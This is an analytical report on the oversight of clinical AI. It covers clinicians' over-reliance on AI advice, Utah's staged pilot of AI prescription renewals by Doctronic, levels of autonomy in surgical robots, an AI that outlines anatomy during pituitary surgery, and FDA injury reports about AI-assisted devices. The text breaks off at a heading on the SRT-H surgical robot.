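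Explaining the AI's advice does not always help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact line of a record that contains a dose makes checking easy, unlike a link to a forty-page guideline.

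Another remedy is to have clinicians form a judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not eliminate it. The dermatology physicians all committed to an answer first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources whether it gave the first or second opinion, so the order may matter less than one would expect.

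This remedy also takes time. It suits diagnosing a patient or reading a scan, where the clinician would have to form an opinion anyway and the software can hide its answer until she has. It makes no sense for an AI scribe, because a doctor who has already written her own note doesn't need the draft.

A second check by software takes less of the clinician's time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning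 than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors a model makes on its own. If several models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light could turn green on a wrong answer and make the physician more confident in it.

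Finally, a hospital can have clinicians review only the cases most likely to be wrong, as the Swedish breast screening trial did with its second radiologist. Suppose software flags 1,000 of the 10,000 messages drafted by the old version, and reviewers who read only those drafts have more time for each and miss only 20% of the errors in them. If the flagged drafts contain half of the 600 errors, reviewers catch 240 and 360 reach patients, compared with 400 under full review. If the flagged drafts contain only a fifth of the errors, 504 reach patients. Selective review lets fewer errors through than full review here only if the flagged drafts contain more than about 42% of them.

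A hospital therefore has to know how well the flags work before it relies on them. A model's own confidence may be a poor guide, as it was with AMIE. The hospital can estimate how many errors the flags miss by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases, as Grow Therapy does.

The hospital also needs to know how many errors its own reviewers miss, which it can measure by repeating the experiments on a small scale. It could plant known errors in a few drafts each week, block those drafts from reaching patients, and count how many of the errors the reviewers correct. If they caught 10 of 60, the hospital would have good reason to try another remedy before buying a tool that depends on their review.

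## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

Doctronic, a New York company, is testing software that renews prescriptions in Utah. The plan would reduce doctors' review in three stages. At first, a doctor approves every renewal. By the last stage, most renewals would go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The pilot is the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

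A patient with high blood pressure may take the same tablet for decades, and someone has to authorise each renewal. The decision is often routine. But an autonomous renewal leads directly to treatment, whereas the autonomous eye test refers patients with a positive result to a specialist before any treatment.

### What the software asks and what it may renew

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, sets the rules for the trial. A patient proves her identity online and sends a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The software checks that the name on it matches hers and looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription database, in case a doctor has since changed the dose.

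The AI asks the patient why she takes the drug, whether it works and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms and recent illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The software must escalate a case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. It must also escalate cases that fall outside its guidelines or are too complex, though the agreement does not define "too complex". Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

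The original list had 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excluded controlled substances and injections. The possible harm from a mistake varied greatly across the list, which included both vitamin E and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

### Which rules Utah waived

Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe. Utah agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also dropped a requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. Privacy law, federal law and patients' right to sue still apply.

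The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot waive rules by itself. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. In this case that was the Division of Professional Licensing. The state's Medical Licensing Board only advises the division, so the pilot could start without the board's consent.

### Three stages of review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
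|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, after the software has acted |

Press accounts differ on these numbers, but the agreement settles them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico report, says doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but phase 1 covers the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a 10% sample, but that phase requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

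The difference matters because the list has nine classes of drugs, so 250 for each class would mean 2,250 checks before any renewal went out unreviewed. If the total is only 250 patients, doctors may review very few renewals of the riskiest drugs. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. If requests were spread evenly across the list, only about seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of them. Even if all seven renewals were free of mistakes, the failure rate could still be as high as 35%, by the formula given earlier for clean cases.

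As with the pilot of 250 notes, if none of the first 250 patients had a harmful renewal, the upper limit on the rate of harmful renewals would be 1.2%, or about 1 in 84. After 1,250 patients without one, the limit would be 0.24%, or about 1 in 420. These limits are too low, because requests that the software escalates don't test its decisions to renew. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of requests. At that rate, phase 1 would test about 180 recommendations and the first two phases together about 900, which raises the limits to 1.7% and 0.33%.

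Phase 3 would be poor at catching rare mistakes. Suppose the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 420 of those renewals is harmful, or about five a month. Doctors who review 5% of renewals would see a harmful one about every four months. By then, many of the earlier patients would have finished a 90-day supply.

Reaching 250 patients does not automatically end phase 1. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement lists what the company has to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for these measures.

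### What the first five months showed

Utah published its first results in May 2026. The table shows the percentages from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* as counts per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 |
| Escalate to a doctor | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 |

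The 65 disputed renewals are the most worrying because they would have gone straight to the pharmacy in a later phase, though they would not necessarily have harmed patients. In these cases the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. A second doctor reviewed them and usually thought the renewal was fine without it. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of the 720 cases, which leaves about 22 that neither approved.

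The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor. The second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 approved renewals.

In the 87 disputed escalations, the doctor thought the software had been too cautious. Such a mistake delays the patient's renewal but doesn't give her the wrong drug, and the AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The software would then probably also approve some of the 193 requests that did need a doctor, and the phase 1 results would come from a more cautious version than the one in use.

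All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. The sample was also small, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of requests. If there were 200, the 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate of about 85% to 95%.

Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That study, which the company's founders helped write, tested urgent care and not prescription renewal, which requires judging whether a drug that suited the patient in the past still does.

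### Where the pilot stands

Utah's pilot had not begun letting AI renew prescriptions without doctors when news reports in January described it doing so. The pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after its announcement, according to Fierce Healthcare. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also describes a doctor approving every recommended renewal.

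The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. It is unclear whether Utah granted one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme after criticism and dropped two drugs from the list, but this doesn't establish that Utah extended the agreement.

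After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to ordinary users. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

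### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, adjust the dose if necessary and check that the drug still works. Otherwise, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when she asks for a renewal. A clinician considers whether the drug caused it.

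The state refused the next day. Officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They said they could change or cancel it if it proved unsafe. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions.

The reply is convincing for phase 1, but it does not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which the software would act before any doctor had reassessed the patient. The board also had reason to complain about the process. The board's chair, Alan Smith, recalled in the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) being told in effect that he and his colleagues had no say. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme in July was a doctor.

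The AI office has since set up a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### What a doctor can't see without the health record

Suppose a man whose kidney function has worsened takes apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. He feels well and answers every question truthfully. Surescripts shows the same dose as before. The software recommends renewal, and the reviewing doctor agrees because she sees only what the software has collected. This renewal would count as a success in the pilot, although a recent test in his health record might have shown that he needed a different dose.

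In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make Doctronic obtain such records. One option was to allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment on her first or second visit. Another was to change nothing. The office chose a third option, which was to recommend one of these steps but let the patient decline and give a reason.

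The office argued mainly that a strict rule would exclude the people who most need the service. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also argued that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suppose. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

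These comparisons are only partly fair. The memorandum includes the caveats that a pharmacist may know the patient and that past records are most useful in long-term illness. An emergency refill also covers a gap until the patient can reach her doctor, whereas Doctronic could renew a drug more than once. The agreement provides for a limit on renewals without a medical visit but does not state the number.

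The office also argued, less convincingly, that full records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memorandum proposes that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal. It also proposes removing flecainide from the list and requiring regular doctor's visits for long-term users of prednisone, a steroid. If these drugs need such checks, the original list had not excluded the drugs for which records matter most.

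Requiring records only for these higher-risk drugs would be a reasonable compromise. A patient without a regular doctor could still renew her allergy tablets online, while a patient on a blood thinner would have to provide a recent test result or talk to a doctor.

### Who would answer for a harmful renewal

The software might renew ibuprofen for a woman who also takes a blood thinner, and the combination could cause a serious bleed. In phase 1, a Doctronic doctor would have approved the prescription, so she could try to hold both the doctor and the company responsible. In phase 3, perhaps no doctor would have seen it. A doctor's name might still be on the prescription, but Utah has agreed not to discipline the doctor merely for that.

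The waiver applies only to enforcement by the state. Under the agreement, an injured patient can still seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the two state agencies that signed it. Doctronic is therefore the most obvious party to sue.

But in its terms of service, Doctronic said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the limit would almost always be $200. In the May memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. It argued that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors can face malpractice claims.

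Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The insurance makes the company more likely to be able to pay damages, but a patient might first have to establish that the company owed her a doctor's duty of care. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford criticises the contract as unclear about the company's accountability, TechTarget reports. The maker of the eye test dealt with this problem by accepting liability in its contracts. Utah could have made the same commitment a condition of the pilot.

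### Expanding what the software may do

Mello also warns of "scope creep". Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than at the start. In Utah, the director of the AI office can amend Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The company already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown the system is safe.

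In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, each under its own agreement. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla Health's app can prescribe a drug that the patient has never taken, but only creams and other skin treatments for acne.

Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. The August AI pilot will have outside evaluators, better access to health records and a formula for deciding which drugs are too risky, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Nolla met the medical board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

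Doctors will review Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the app must reach 95% agreement with the reviewing doctors before it can advance. It must also catch every "hard stop", a patient who is not eligible for the drug and has to see a doctor instead.

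Doctronic's software would fail this standard with 91% agreement and pass with 97%, so the rule has to specify whether a second doctor's opinion counts. Meeting the second target may prove little at first. If 10 of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the app catches them all, it could still miss as many as 26% of future hard stops. The likely harm is small, though, because acne treatments mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling. They would have been a better choice than blood thinners for testing the staged removal of review.

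### The FDA's position and proposals to license AI

Utah can waive state rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives consider the software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think the FDA has authority over it as a medical device. The executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the agency for permission.

In January the FDA declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The exemption for decision support would be hard to apply in the later phases, when no professional would review a renewal beforehand. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to the states or eventually require authorisation. The FDA has not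 judged the software as it did the eye test, so its inaction is not evidence that the software is safe.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants software to meet common standards before it practises, as doctors do through years of training and exams. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, agrees that the standards should be very high and doubts that AI can meet them.

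A licence for software would have to be narrower than a doctor's, because an update can change the decisions for every patient at once, while a doctor's skills rarely change overnight and her mistakes affect only her own patients. The licence would have to cover one version of the software and a fixed list of drugs, with a new test after any significant change. The body issuing it would need the medical expertise to judge the evidence and the power to suspend the licence. Utah's medical board did not have that power in April 2026 and could only ask for a suspension.

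## Robots and AI guidance in operating rooms today

Most surgical robots do less on their own than Utah's prescription software is meant to do. Headlines about robots and AI in surgery cover three different arrangements. In teleoperation, the surgeon makes every movement and the robot copies it. In AI guidance, software shows the surgeon information, such as the likely position of an artery, and the surgeon decides what to do. A few machines also carry out a step themselves, such as cutting bone along a plan the surgeon has approved.

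Teleoperated robots, AI guidance and machines that cut by themselves need different checks. A hospital that buys a teleoperated robot mainly has to make sure the equipment works and its surgeons can use it. A surgeon with AI guidance has to notice wrong advice while operating. When a machine cuts by itself, most of the checking has to happen before it starts.

### The humanoid robot that removed gallbladders

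The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) describes how humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs at the University of California San Diego. Surgeons controlled the robots, as the word "teleoperated" in the title indicates, but someone who saw only a photograph of a human-shaped machine holding instruments over an operating table could easily think it was working on its own.

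*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two operations in which the same senior surgeon controlled a humanoid robot from a console, using two hand controllers and a headset that showed the view from a camera inside the animal. Software calculated how the robot's wrists had to turn so that each instrument followed the surgeon's hand while pivoting at the incision, but it did not decide where to cut.

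| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time the surgeon was controlling the instruments | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Times staff recalibrated or repositioned the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than one minute | 7 | 4 |
| Complications | None major | Minor bile spillage and bleeding where the gallbladder had been attached to the liver |

The times in the first row exclude pauses, so the operations lasted longer than listed. The second operation was faster but had the complications, which the team controlled with suction and heat. Two animals are too few to show whether the surgeon was improving or the second gallbladder was easier to remove.

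People also did more of the work than the college's account implies. The account mentions an operation by two humanoids working together, but the second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly. A human assistant held them for most of both operations. The surgical team also had no clip applier that fitted the robot, so they moved one robotic arm aside and closed off the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments.

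The robot followed the surgeon's hand with a delay of about 156 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 150 milliseconds that researchers consider acceptable for surgical robots. An instrument tip moving at two centimetres a second is therefore about 3 millimetres behind where the surgeon has steered it. In bench tests, the tip stayed within about 1.3 millimetres of a straight line but typically strayed 10 millimetres from a circle 8 centimetres across. Surgical robots already in hospitals are accurate to about a millimetre.

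The humanoid is cheaper and smaller than a standard surgical robot and can hold instruments made for human hands. In a training exercise that involved moving small objects between pegs, surgeons took an average of 560 seconds with the humanoid, 878 with hand-held instruments and 118 with the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot. After the pig operations, four people rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5, and the American College of Surgeons reports that clinical use is years away.

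A group at Johns Hopkins University used the same model of robot to hold the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) write that the human operator met the cognitive demands "for now". Both projects tested whether a human-shaped body is suitable for surgery, not whether software can perform it. The software SRT-H has carried out part of a gallbladder operation without a surgeon moving the instruments, but only on organs removed from pigs.

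### Six levels of surgical autonomy

In 2017, Yang and colleagues adapted the levels used for self-driving cars to medical robots. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 5. Researchers define the levels slightly differently. The table mostly follows *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which starts at level 1.

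| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing by itself; the surgeon moves the instrument by hand | ArtiSential, the hand-held forceps that the San Diego team attached to its robot |
| 1: robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
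| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which cuts bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes decisions and performs a whole procedure with little human intervention | None |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | None |

Yang and colleagues themselves put teleoperated robots at level 0, though others class the da Vinci as level 1. The disagreement matters little, because nobody claims that the da Vinci performs surgery by itself.

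Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and December 2023 and found 49. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. The count covers products, not operations, so it doesn't show how often surgeons use the more automated ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still cites these percentages and describes the level 3 robots as able to suture under supervision, but none of the three does so. One cuts bone, one positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants.

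A robot can be highly automated without AI if it follows a fixed plan. TSolution One uses no machine learning, according to its FDA documents and its maker's marketing. Of the seven robots at levels 2 and 3, only Senhance, which can steer its own camera, had FDA documents that described machine learning features. Some AI programs, in turn, control no equipment and only display information, such as the outline of an artery on a screen.

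The levels don't measure risk either. A robot that harvests hair is at level 3 and a da Vinci removing part of a lung is at level 1, but a mistake in the lung operation could kill the patient.

The FDA considers none of these robots autonomous. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, surgeons control the instruments directly and continuously and are responsible for safety. This describes the da Vinci well, but not a robot that cuts bone while the surgeon watches.

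### Machines that cut along an approved plan

Before a knee replacement with the TSolution One robot, the patient has a CT scan. Planning software uses the scan to build a three-dimensional model of the bone and plan the operation to fit the patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews and approves the plan. In the operating room, the surgeon matches the model to the real bone, a step called *registration*. The robot then cuts the bone to fit the implant while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor, ready to stop it.

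Registration works because bone is rigid. It has the same shape on the operating table as in the scan, so six numbers describe its location, three for position and three for rotation. Once the system has located enough points on the surface, it can calculate where every other point lies. This doesn't work for a gallbladder, which changes shape whenever someone pulls on it. Even the incisions moved as the San Diego pigs breathed, and the robot's software had to keep adjusting for the movement.

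Other automated machines deal with tissue that moves or changes shape by keeping the target still or using recent images. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and attaches the eye to the machine. The lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue under it in a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet, and the surgeon maps the tissue to remove using ultrasound and camera images taken during the procedure. The prostate is soft, but it has little time to change shape before the jet starts.

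*Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery and bone cutting at level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put the same bone cutting at level 3. A report that level 4 surgery has arrived may therefore be about a type of robot that surgeons have used for years.

In all these procedures, the surgeon reviews the plan before the machine acts but does not approve each cut. Her review can catch an implant of the wrong size but not a registration error made afterwards. If the match between model and bone is off by 2 millimetres, every cut will be too. The monitor may still look right because it relies on the same match. She therefore needs an independent check, such as touching a known landmark with a pointer and seeing whether the screen shows it in the right place.

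### AI outlines in pituitary surgery

In August 2026, University College London Hospitals (UCLH) announced what it called the world's first successful AI-assisted operation of its kind. Surgeons had operated in May on Rhys Hibbert, 48, who had an 11-millimetre tumour on his pituitary gland that threatened his sight (Stanciuc, 2026, *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*). The brain tumour charity brainstrust explained that the AI did not perform the operation.

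The pituitary gland sits behind the nose in a bony hollow called the sella. Surgeons reach it with a camera and instruments passed through the nostrils, then open the bone and the membrane behind it. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run along both sides of the sella, and the optic nerves pass above it. Before opening the bone, the surgeon has to be sure where the sella ends and the arteries begin.

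In *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery*, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained software to outline these structures on live video. Two trainee neurosurgeons marked the anatomy on 2,157 images from 110 earlier operations, and a senior surgeon checked some of their work. The team trained the model on images from 97 of the patients and tested it on images from the other 13.

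| Structure | Share of the marked area that was correct | Share of the structure that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Sella | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Carotid arteries | 54.3% | 13.6% |

The model was fairly good at finding the sella, where the surgeon should enter, but very poor at finding the arteries to avoid. The team had set no formal pass mark. Because the dataset was small, the team then retrained the model on all 110 patients and later added each trial patient to the training data. This probably improved the versions used in surgery, but it left no patients to test them on.

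The group had also tested whether an earlier model helped people recognise the sella. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, asked 24 students, trainees and experts to outline it on six still images, then showed them the AI's outline and let them change their own. The researchers scored each outline by how well it overlapped with the correct one, with 100% for a perfect match. Students improved from 66.2% to 78.9%, but experts only from 73.4% to 74.5%. After people saw the AI's version, 22% of the students' outlines and 17% of the experts' got worse. Everyone also got a second look at each image, which may explain part of the improvement.

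#### What the surgeon saw and controlled

During the trial operations, the main screen showed the usual camera picture. The AI's outlines appeared on a second monitor, and only when the surgical team pressed a foot pedal. Another pedal displayed the model's confidence, for example "Sella: 92%". As with AMIE, a high figure doesn't mean the model is right. The software ran on a computer in the operating room, so it didn't need an internet connection. It usually added a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

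The surgeon made every movement and did not have to look at the outlines. The team used them just before opening the bone and the membrane, when surgeons also use scans and an ultrasound probe that detects blood flow. The outlines were therefore one of several sources of information and, at this stage, mainly a teaching aid. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the display was intended for trainees and nurses rather than the lead surgeon.

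The first patient in the trial paper is a 48-year-old man, evidently Hibbert. The model used in his operation outlined only the sella, and it wrongly extended the outline over a carotid artery, marking a place where a cut could be fatal as part of the safe area. News reports described the AI as doing more. The news agency dpa-AFX wrote that it had helped identify nerves and blood vessels during Hibbert's operation.

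The mistake did no harm, and the surgeons removed the whole tumour. An experienced pituitary surgeon would probably recognise such an error, but the display is mainly for trainees, who would be less likely to notice it. In the 2024 experiment, students and junior trainees changed 69% of their outlines after seeing the AI's, while experts changed 39%.

Another group had already used AI during pituitary surgery to draw boxes around structures, and AI had outlined anatomy in live abdominal operations. The London team claims only that, to its knowledge, it was the first to report precise outlines together with clinical results and the staff's experience of the system for a series of patients in live neurosurgery.

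#### What the trial measures

The trial mainly tested whether the system works in a real operating room without getting in the way. A researcher took notes during each operation, and the team recorded the surgical video, the outlines and the room. Staff filled in questionnaires, and reviewers counted distractions and scored the surgeon's technique from the video.

The system worked in six of the eight operations. It failed before the other two, both on the same day, because the computer did not restart properly. No significant distractions were recorded, and none of the eight patients had a complication during surgery. The surgeon's technique score for this part of the operation averaged 27.2 out of 30, compared with 28.6 in earlier operations. The team did not consider the drop meaningful, and some of the patients had unusually difficult anatomy. The average score was 27 in the two operations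 without working AI.

The researchers improved the model between sessions and added the carotid arteries starting with the fourth patient. By the eighth patient, the artery outlines were more accurate and steadier. But in the sixth operation, on a man who had already had two such operations, the outlines were only partly correct and the surgeons noticed a lag. Instruments in front of the camera could also distort the outlines.

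After six operations without harm from the AI, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 39%, by the formula for clean cases. The trial also had no comparison group. The next stage, with 20 to 30 patients at the same hospital, will mainly test safety and refine the system. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery* warns that such models are sensitive to the type of camera, its colour settings, bleeding and the surgeon's style, so a hospital elsewhere would need its own test.

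Similar tools are appearing in other operations. The Independent's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026) describes one that surgeons at St Mark's, a specialist bowel hospital in England, first used in June.

### Injury reports about AI-assisted devices

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson company that then made the system, announced that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points the surgeon chooses.

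In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined reports to the FDA about the device. In about three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where the system allegedly gave the wrong position for an instrument. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, and another had a punctured skull base. Two had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

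Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the device. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

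Integra is right about the limits of a single report. The person who files it may know that a patient was injured but not why, and a surgeon can damage a carotid artery without using AI. The FDA warns that the reports are often incomplete, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame by themselves.

The increase is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that the AI was at fault either. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in roughly four, about nine times as many per year. If surgeons had also used the device nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity about lawsuits can also prompt people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored. But some injuries go unreported to the FDA, so the true number could be higher.

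The wider figures have the same weakness. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products, but only 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one and that no patient was harmed. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal scans, mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

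Recalls allow a better comparison. Reuters cites a study in which 60 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that AI devices reach the market with more undiscovered faults, although a recall doesn't mean that a patient was injured.

One reason may be that the rules require little testing on patients. Most AI devices reach the American market because the maker shows that they resemble an older product, which may have had no AI. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 surgical robots. The FDA also has fewer people to look for problems. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main testing unit left after cuts in early 2025.

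To find out whether AI contributed to an injury, investigators would need to know which version of the software was running and what it displayed at the time. The UCLH team keeps records of both. A hospital that buys a navigation system could ask the maker to do the same, so that investigators could compare the position shown on the screen with the damage visible on a later scan.

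## Autonomous surgery in the laboratory and its distance from patients

A robot can cut bone along a plan made beforehand, but it has to keep adjusting to what its camera shows when it operates on a gallbladder or a bowel. Researchers have built robots that can do this for short parts of an operation and have tested them on live animals and on animal organs. None of the experimental systems described below has operated on a patient.

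The best-known system is SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, from a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins and Stanford universities. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it completed one phase of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without a surgeon moving the instruments. The tests were ex vivo, meaning the organs were outside a living body.

### How SRT-H learned to clip and cut

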